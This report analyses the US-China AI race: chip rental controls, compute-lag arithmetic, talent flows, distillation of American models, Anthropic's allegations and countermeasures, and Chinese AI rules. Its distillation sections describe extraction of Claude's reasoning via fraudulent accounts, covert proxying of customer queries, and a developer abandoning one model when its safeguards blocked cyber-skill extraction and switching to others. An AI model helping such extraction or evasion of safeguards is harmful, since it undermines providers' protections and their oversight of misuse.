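80,000 Hours reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there, or about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. They planned to train their model and fly home with it.

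### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule extended the controls to rental. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, so suppliers would need a licence even for a modest training run.

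The rule also blocks some obvious ways round it:

- BIS adds up the compute in linked data centres, so an operator cannot simply split one customer's work between two connected buildings.
- A foreign company also needs a licence to train a model on a Chinese company's behalf, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
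- Chips already in a foreign data centre can come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

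BIS will consider licence applications case by case rather than refuse them all, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. The restriction's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants. A company might also rent small blocks of chips in several unconnected data centres, but training a large model that way is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

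A week later, Reuters reported the first effects on Chinese developers in a story that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of the story's unnamed sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware, citing the same Reuters reporting, instead attributed the delay to reduced access to chips.

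The dates support the source's version. The rule had been in force for only a week, and operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But access may have started to shrink a little earlier, since Nvidia told data centre operators at the start of November that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware also mentions a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which is consistent with Chinese customers having left.

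Moonshot has more to lose because it rents its chips and prefers foreign providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas compute, the time between major releases could grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. This is a worst-case estimate, and the source can't be checked. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too. The White House has accused the company of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

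A chip shortage should affect the largest models first. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that new limits on distillation hurt the smaller updates between flagships, while limits on rental hurt the long pretraining runs that flagships need. Zhipu's releases fit this pattern so far. Reuters reported that GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, was delayed. That same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

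If K4 came out in July 2027 instead of January, and no other Chinese developer released a better model first, the Chinese lag would grow by up to six months. But other Chinese developers may be less exposed. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on foreign data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. DeepSeek and Zhipu are working with Huawei to adapt their systems. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but also expects the switch to domestic chips to make Chinese developers harder to cut off later.

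### Turning a compute ratio into months

To convert a ratio into a lag, one has to work out when the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. If the leader has *r* times as much and its compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the lag in months is

t = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g).

At fivefold growth, a ratio of 16 gives a lead of 12 × 2.77 / 1.61, or about 21 months. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both quote IFP's figure of 13 months, but neither gives the growth rate that IFP assumed. For the formula to give 13 months at the same ratio, *g* must be about 13.

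ChinaTalk says only that IFP relied on how capabilities have historically scaled with compute. The rate is most likely so high because it includes better software as well as more chips. An improved training method gets the same result from less compute, so it has the same effect as adding chips. Fivefold growth in chips multiplied by a 2.6-fold yearly gain from software would give 13.

Whether the lag is 13 or 21 months depends on whether Chinese developers keep up with American methods. If they do, current software partly makes up for their smaller chip stock, and their latest model matches an American one from 13 months earlier that was built with more chips but older software. If their methods are as far behind as their chip stock, the lag is 21 months.

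| American advantage in compute | Lag at fivefold yearly growth | Lag at 13-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 10.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 5 times | 12.0 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 17.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 16 times | 20.7 months | 13.0 months |

In every row, the lag is longer than the four and a half to six months measured on the days Chinese models were released in 2026. At 13-fold growth a year, a lag that short corresponds to a compute ratio of only about three. Either the ratio of 16 is too high, or something is making up for most of the missing chips. IFP's main candidate is distillation, which it thinks closes about half of the 13-month lag. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

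The formula can also estimate how long the follower would take to catch up, but then *g* has to be the follower's growth rate. Judging by compute alone, if American developers stopped and Chinese effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the lead would last 13 months. If chip shortages and the lack of new American methods held Chinese growth to fivefold a year, the lead would last 21 months.

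Because the relation is logarithmic, a large cut in compute shortens the lead by fewer months than one might expect. If American developers halved their compute, they would lose a little over three months of lead at 13-fold growth and about five months at fivefold growth. Either loss would be large, since the measured lead is about five months. These figures assume steady growth, which neither side can count on.

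### Does scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of export controls argue that Chinese engineers learn to do more with less when chips are scarce. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in Hindustan Times, made this case and called the controls counterproductive. Its example was Zhipu's GLM-4.5, which ran on eight of the weaker Nvidia H20 chips that the United States let China buy. But customers needed the eight chips to run the finished model, and training a model takes far more.

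DeepSeek-R1 is a better example. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Chan also supported part of the argument in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, saying that Chinese companies focus on efficiency partly because they lack compute and capital.

Epoch AI's reply is that efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese developers more than American ones. If both use the same improvement, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. Its essay gives several reasons to expect no large Chinese advantage:

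- Developers find better methods by running experiments, which take up most of their compute, so a company with more chips can try more ideas.
- Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.
- Anyone can copy a published method. DeepSeek's best-known ones are public, so American companies can use them too.
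- Copying takes time. Academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Even a developer that understood a rival's method immediately might need three months for a new training run.

Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They would not need to experiment this much if they could simply copy American methods.

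The essay is right that DeepSeek's success with little compute does not mean China is gaining on the United States overall, because American companies can apply the same methods to many more chips. American companies also publish less about their own methods, so the exchange of methods probably favours them. However, the essay relies more on reasoning and a few cases than on direct measurement, and it does not rule out a breakthrough that would let developers with few chips compete.

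A shortage of chips and good data can also encourage imitation. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher says this shortage led some Chinese developers to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". The newsletter also describes Chinese developers as world leaders in research on model efficiency, so the shortage seems to have encouraged both imitation and efficiency research.

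The critics' other argument, that controls push China into making its own chips, looks stronger in the long run. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 shows how much it wants its own chip industry. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but is much less sure about later years.

### Where the researchers are

China has no comparable shortage of researchers. The usual evidence comes from NeurIPS, the main academic conference on AI. According to Brookings, as many as half of the researchers at top conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022 were Chinese. The October 2026 Hindustan Times article says that more than half of the world's top researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by NeurIPS papers. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of these researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing number stay to work there.

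These figures are based on where researchers come from, so someone who studied in Beijing and works for OpenAI adds to China's share even though their work adds to America's capability. Epoch AI says the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to who builds frontier models, because the leading American companies keep much of their work unpublished.

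Pay helps explain why researchers stay at American companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. At DeepSeek they earn between $100,000 and $200,000, or about half as much as their American counterparts after adjusting for the cost of living. American companies can also offer more chips to researchers who want to test ideas at scale.

But The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. News outlets disagree about how sudden the fall was. SAN writes that the number dropped by 80 per cent in 2025 alone, while The Next Web writes that 80 per cent of the whole decline came in the last year. Both describe a severe recent drop. If 100 scholars moved in 2017 and 11 move now, about 55 moved the year before by SAN's account and about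 82 by The Next Web's.

This is a serious warning for the American lead, but its effect would be slow, because the figure counts new arrivals and companies depend mostly on the researchers they already have. The figure also covers all nationalities, and someone who doesn't go to the United States may go to Europe or stay at home without helping a Chinese developer. SAN says that China is trying to bring Chinese-born researchers back from the United States. If many of the researchers already there left, that would affect American companies much faster than fewer arrivals would.

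Talent can only partly replace compute. By the formula, Chinese researchers would have to train four times as efficiently to cut a 13-month lag to six and a half, and 16 times as efficiently to remove it. These figures assume that American developers don't adopt the same improvements, which is unlikely when Chinese companies publish so many of their methods. Brookings rightly objects that distillation alone does not explain Chinese progress, because American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the published work. Good researchers make better use of each chip and can quickly adopt other people's discoveries, but the supply of chips still limits the experiments they can run.

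American restraint might change where some researchers go, but probably not by much. The number moving to the United States collapsed while American companies were developing AI as fast as they could, so speed was not enough to attract people. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought development was too fast, and a slower pace might have kept him. Delaying releases would leave researchers with the same pay and chips, whereas a strict limit on compute would remove one reason to work in the United States. But even if American developers halved their compute, they would still have about eight times as much as their Chinese rivals on IFP's figures, so anyone who left for more chips would have little reason to choose China.

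## How Chinese developers learn from American models

Judging by compute alone, Chinese models should trail American ones by a year or more, but in 2026 they were about five months behind when released. Fast following is the usual explanation, and distillation is its best-documented form. Estimates of how much distillation contributes range from about three to seven months of progress, and all rest on thin evidence.

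### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT mostly see only text, so distillation now usually means using one model's text as training data for another:

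1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems. The choice and number of prompts let it target particular skills, as CNAS (2026) notes.
2. The teacher answers. The developer stores each prompt with the answer and, where possible, the reasoning that the teacher wrote out first.
3. The developer discards bad examples. It can run a program to see whether it works, or compare a result with the known answer.
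4. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

In symbols, the training in the last step reduces

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token number *t*, and *p* is the probability the student gives to that token. The more probable the student finds the teacher's text, the lower L becomes.

A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, from which the student learns almost nothing about how to solve the problem. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes step-by-step reasoning as the most expensive capability to build.

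American developers built that capability largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. They now spend more than half their compute on RL and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the October Hindustan Times article. Much of this compute goes to failed attempts. A model that solves a hard problem 1% of the time needs 100 attempts, on average, to produce one success, and the only feedback on a long attempt may be a pass or a fail. A teacher model that can already solve the problem can supply a worked solution in one or two tries, and the student model gets feedback on every token.

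Distillation doesn't remove the need for RL. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert's point that a developer usually has to do its own large-scale RL to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. A teacher model can make this RL cheaper too, by creating tasks and grading the student's attempts.

The October article reports one experiment with clear numbers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. So distillation can teach a weak model a great deal. But the experiment shows much less about Chinese dependence on American models:

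- The teacher was DeepSeek's own, so the company could see all its reasoning and use it as much as it liked. Nobody outside Anthropic has that kind of access to Claude.
- The student was small and started from a low score. A model that is already close to the frontier has less to learn from a teacher.
- Mathematics has answers that are easy to check, which makes good examples easy to select.
- The two scores do not show how much compute DeepSeek would have needed to reach 45.8 per cent through RL, so they do not measure a saving.

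Results for other student models of DeepSeek-R1 depend heavily on the student's size and the test. Epoch AI's figures are for students that are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA tests science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
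| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second largest | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Second smallest | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model scores fairly close to its teacher on MATH, but it gets barely a third of the teacher's score on AIME. An estimate of distillation's value based on MATH alone would therefore be far too high.

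### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it forbids customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named four more companies and reported much larger numbers.

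| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
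| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they can't be used to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's figure works out at about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average over three months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) describes Anthropic's June letter to two senators, which reported 28.8 million exchanges from Alibaba between April and June. These partly overlap with the 151 million, so adding them to the total would count some exchanges twice.

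The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and long tasks carried out by agents. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and also had Claude help with its AI research. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. In Moonshot's case, the customers thought Claude's answers came from Kimi, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime, the seventh company, bought transcripts from data vendors.

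Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is better evidence of dependence than the totals are, because MiniMax's developers evidently thought the newest American model worth learning from immediately.

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the accused companies, and it used the findings in its February post to argue for export controls. It attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence", based largely on account data that outsiders cannot inspect.

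But other evidence supports Anthropic's account. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Cheung documents that Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own papers. The claim of large-scale distillation is therefore well supported, though the exact counts depend on Anthropic's word.

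The accused companies have said little in public. CNN asked the three companies that Anthropic named in February for comment, and *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) noted that DeepSeek had yet to answer similar accusations from OpenAI. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

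On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, which Google, for example, uses to make its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The dispute is over permission, and Toner describes the Chinese developers' conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. It is less clear whether the conduct also amounts to theft of trade secrets.

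Accusations about particular models are harder to support. A week after Kimi K3's release, researchers responded to American officials by saying there was no evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build it, and some pointed to its technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot trained Kimi models on Claude's reasoning, but does not name K3.

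### Other ways of following

Distillation mainly supplies training data. A follower can also save effort in at least four other ways, none of which requires access to an American model.

**Published methods.** After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Just knowing that an approach works lets a follower work on it without first trying the alternatives.

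**Cheaper data.** American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for RL environments, the simulated workplaces and tests in which models practise. Vendors often sell the same material more widely a few months later. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical developers, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. The one that waits gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else.

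When researchers move to another company or country, they take what they know with them, and a valuable training method may be short enough to explain in a sentence or two.

Toner gives three recent cases of theft. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. Only Ding's case has a clear connection to China, and the testimony does not establish that any of the stolen material improved a Chinese model.

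Stealing a model's weights would be far more serious than any of these methods. Distillation yields a partial imitation after months of work, whereas a thief with the weights has the whole model immediately. The lag in that model's capabilities would shrink to the time the theft took.

Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers can stay so close behind American ones. She considers several other factors at least as important, including Chinese innovation. She acknowledges that this is a judgement, because public information does not show how much distillation contributes.

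### How many months it is worth

The most detailed estimate comes from the think tank IFP, which expects a 13-month lag from compute alone and finds that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of it. IFP's other figures fit a 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, and at that rate 6.5 months is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. 80,000 Hours compares distillation to having four times as many chips, but this is probably IFP's estimate in different units and so adds no independent support.

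IFP's result depends on that factor of four, which it calibrated on what ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments. As noted above, those experiments are limited as evidence because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and the student models were much smaller than a frontier model.

Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found two rough comparisons. In the first, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI called Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. In the second, OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. That near-tie is weak evidence,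 for the same reason as the near-ties on Arena.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. By the formula, a twofold saving accounts for 3.2 months of lag and a sixfold saving for 8.4 months. A several-fold saving could therefore explain a modest part of the missing lag or most of it.

Subtracting the observed lag from the lag that compute alone predicts gives a similar range for the contribution of distillation. IFP's predicted 13 months minus Epoch's seven-month average leaves six months, close to 6.5. Using the five-month lag typical of release days in 2026 leaves eight. If the American advantage in compute is tenfold instead of the 16-fold that IFP assumes, the predicted lag falls to 10.8 months, and subtracting the seven-month average leaves less than four. These estimates also include the effect of everything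 else that helps Chinese developers keep up, from stolen secrets to their own good ideas.

Other estimates are vaguer. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington organisation, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the gap at three to six months, so his estimate implies that distillation could be narrowing it by slightly less than that. The article does not explain how he reached the figure. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of fast following together narrow the gap by somewhat more than 6.5 months, which is reasonable, since IFP counted only distillation.

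The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag of a few months between American and Chinese models is itself evidence of distillation, because it fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than independent invention. But a steady lag is equally consistent with Chinese developers progressing independently at the same rate as American ones.

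The benefit also varies by skill. MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, concentrated on coding, and Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier in coding. This is consistent with Chinese developers having distilled coding most heavily, although they may also have worked hardest on a skill that customers pay for.

### Chinese inventions and ByteDance's ban

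Ideas also move from China to the United States. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text, so the model needs less memory to run. Its GRPO method makes RL cheaper. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / standard deviation of r,

where rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was, and GRPO does without it.

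ChinaTalk accepts that such inventions reach American developers, but thinks that American inventions far outnumber them. The leading American companies publish little about their methods, so it is hard to know how much they have borrowed. A smaller but better-documented case is Inkling, a Western model whose developers drew on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi when they trained it, according to *America’s Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. They could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models. Sequoia adds that distillation does not explain the whole Chinese lead in open models.

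ByteDance's decision to stop distilling other companies' models shows that a Chinese developer can choose to do without the practice. In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division to distil only the company's own models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation copies what Claude can already do, so it helps a company catch up but not overtake. The Information reported a different motive, avoiding trouble with the White House. AI Under Heaven gives both accounts.

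Zhang also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times, and the company can accept this because it has other sources of income. His admission suggests that distillation gives Chinese developers an advantage. It cannot show how large the advantage is, partly because ByteDance had already banned, on paper, distillation of closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT in 2023.

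The Communist Party has not adopted Zhang's view. On 1 August its theoretical magazine *Qiushi* defended distillation as a legitimate practice that keeps AI development open. If Chinese developers come to agree with Zhang, they will do so for commercial reasons and without pressure from Beijing.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

American companies and officials began to coordinate in the spring. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation, both houses of Congress worked on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint mechanism to counter it, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

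On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new measures had reduced the data that distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, the largest claimed effect. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract that reasoning, and bans, caps or bills persistent abusers. Anthropic says the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate case in 1,000. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent, according to ChinaTalk.

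The 90 to 99 per cent reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes as "10 to 100 times lower" than before. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and if Anthropic missed any extraction, the true reduction is smaller.

Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a small model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90 per cent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, still more than the R1 experiments needed, while a 99 per cent cut would have left it with 1 billion, which is less than they needed. A frontier model probably needs more data than those small models did, but the comparison shows that a very large cut in data need not reduce what a model learns by the same proportion.

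Anthropic expects attackers to get round the new measures eventually. Customers who use Claude to write software also need to see the code and the actions Claude takes, and a rival developer can test that code and train on whatever works. ChinaTalk therefore expects hidden reasoning to protect mathematics better than coding, which is where Chinese developers seem to have learned most. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about the whole effort, but it appeared in the summer, before the October measures.

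When one company defends its models, distillers can also turn to another company's. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to learn cyber skills from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Defences therefore work better when all the leading companies adopt them, but they are expensive. Anthropic may be giving up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, and Toner warns that badly designed restrictions could make American companies less competitive.

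One unnamed source blamed the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 partly on these defences, which is an early sign that they work. Whether Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 would be a clearer test. But the American rule on rented chips took effect only five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so either the rule or the defences could cause a longer lag. By Kyle Chan's distinction, weaker updates between flagship models would suggest that the defences were the cause, while late flagships would suggest that the shortage of chips was.

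## What Chinese policy aims at and what its rules require

Chips and distillation affect how fast Chinese developers can move. Their government's goals for AI would also affect how they respond if American companies slowed down. The harm their models could do depends partly on what Chinese law lets them release.

### What Beijing wants from AI

China's main AI policy, a plan called "AI Plus", aims to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published it in August 2025. Its headline targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan sets no date for human-level AI.

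Investment loosely fits that emphasis. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, though a country with so many factories would buy robots anyway. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI. CIW argues that the true gap is considerably smaller because state funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly over those 24 years, that is less than $8 billion a year, which would still leave most of the gap. Neither total includes what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue.

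Evidence also suggests that some people in China want more than AI adoption. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence", and Beijing's city government published measures to promote it a month later. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so these documents don't prove that officials were aiming for human-level AI.

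Some Chinese developers are clearly pursuing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the first as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was Alibaba's ultimate aim. Such statements help with recruitment and share prices, but Alibaba had also promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

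Neither aim gives Chinese developers a reason to slow down when Americans do. Factory owners want better models whichever country is ahead, and a company that wants superintelligence would welcome a pause by its rivals. The two aims differ more in how hard Beijing would push AI development. A government that mainly wants adoption is less likely to pool the country's chips in a single project, which the AI Futures Project's scenario assumed Beijing would do.

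### Rules for services offered in China

Most of the binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the Chinese internet. They apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China.

The oldest of these rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within ten working days of launch. The filing describes the type of algorithm, its uses and the company's own assessment of it. A company that fails to file can get a warning, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) if it refuses to correct the problem. In January 2023 the CAC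 extended the filing duty to deep synthesis, which includes deepfakes and other generated media.

The main rules for chatbots are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which six other government bodies co-signed and which took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider is responsible for what its model generates and must train it on lawfully obtained data. If the service can influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment, which in practice regulators treat as a condition of launch. Regulators can suspend the service and can fine the provider under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

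The 2023 measures exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company may train as powerful a model as it likes and use it in-house without this review.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put a visible notice on AI-generated material that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears to be AI-generated. The labelling rules leave punishment to existing laws.

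An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 brought AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it adds no new test that developers must pass. Its larger practical effect is on penalties. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is now 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum under the algorithm rules.

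The newest rules cover chatbots that act as companions. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, as Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reported, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* (2026), providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, step in when a user seems to be in danger, and get a parent's consent for children under 14. They must also send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace administration when they launch a service and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they do not involve continuous emotional interaction.

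Companies that break the companion rules face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if a user's life or health suffers serious harm, according to *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ that draws on Bloomberg. Regulators can also stop new registrations or close the service, which would cost a large company far more than the fine. That may be why the biggest developers began switching off their AI characters before the rules took effect, as *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reported in Russia's state daily, Российская газета.

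### One model from training to launch

Suppose Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, builds a successor to Kimi K3 and wants to offer it as a chatbot in China. The numbers below come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document that later became the basis of a national standard.

1. Moonshot samples each source of training data. It should reject a source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.
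2. It tests the trained model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests the model's refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of 500 or more forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A model that avoids every political subject would therefore fail.
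4. Moonshot sends the results to Beijing's municipal cyberspace office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials try out the model and pass the application to the national CAC, which can ask for changes.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, Moonshot launches the chatbot, displays the filing number and labels what the model generates. If it later adds a companion character, it owes the municipal office another safety assessment.

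A model could answer 25 of the 500 forbidden questions and still pass. That error rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen more infectious.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

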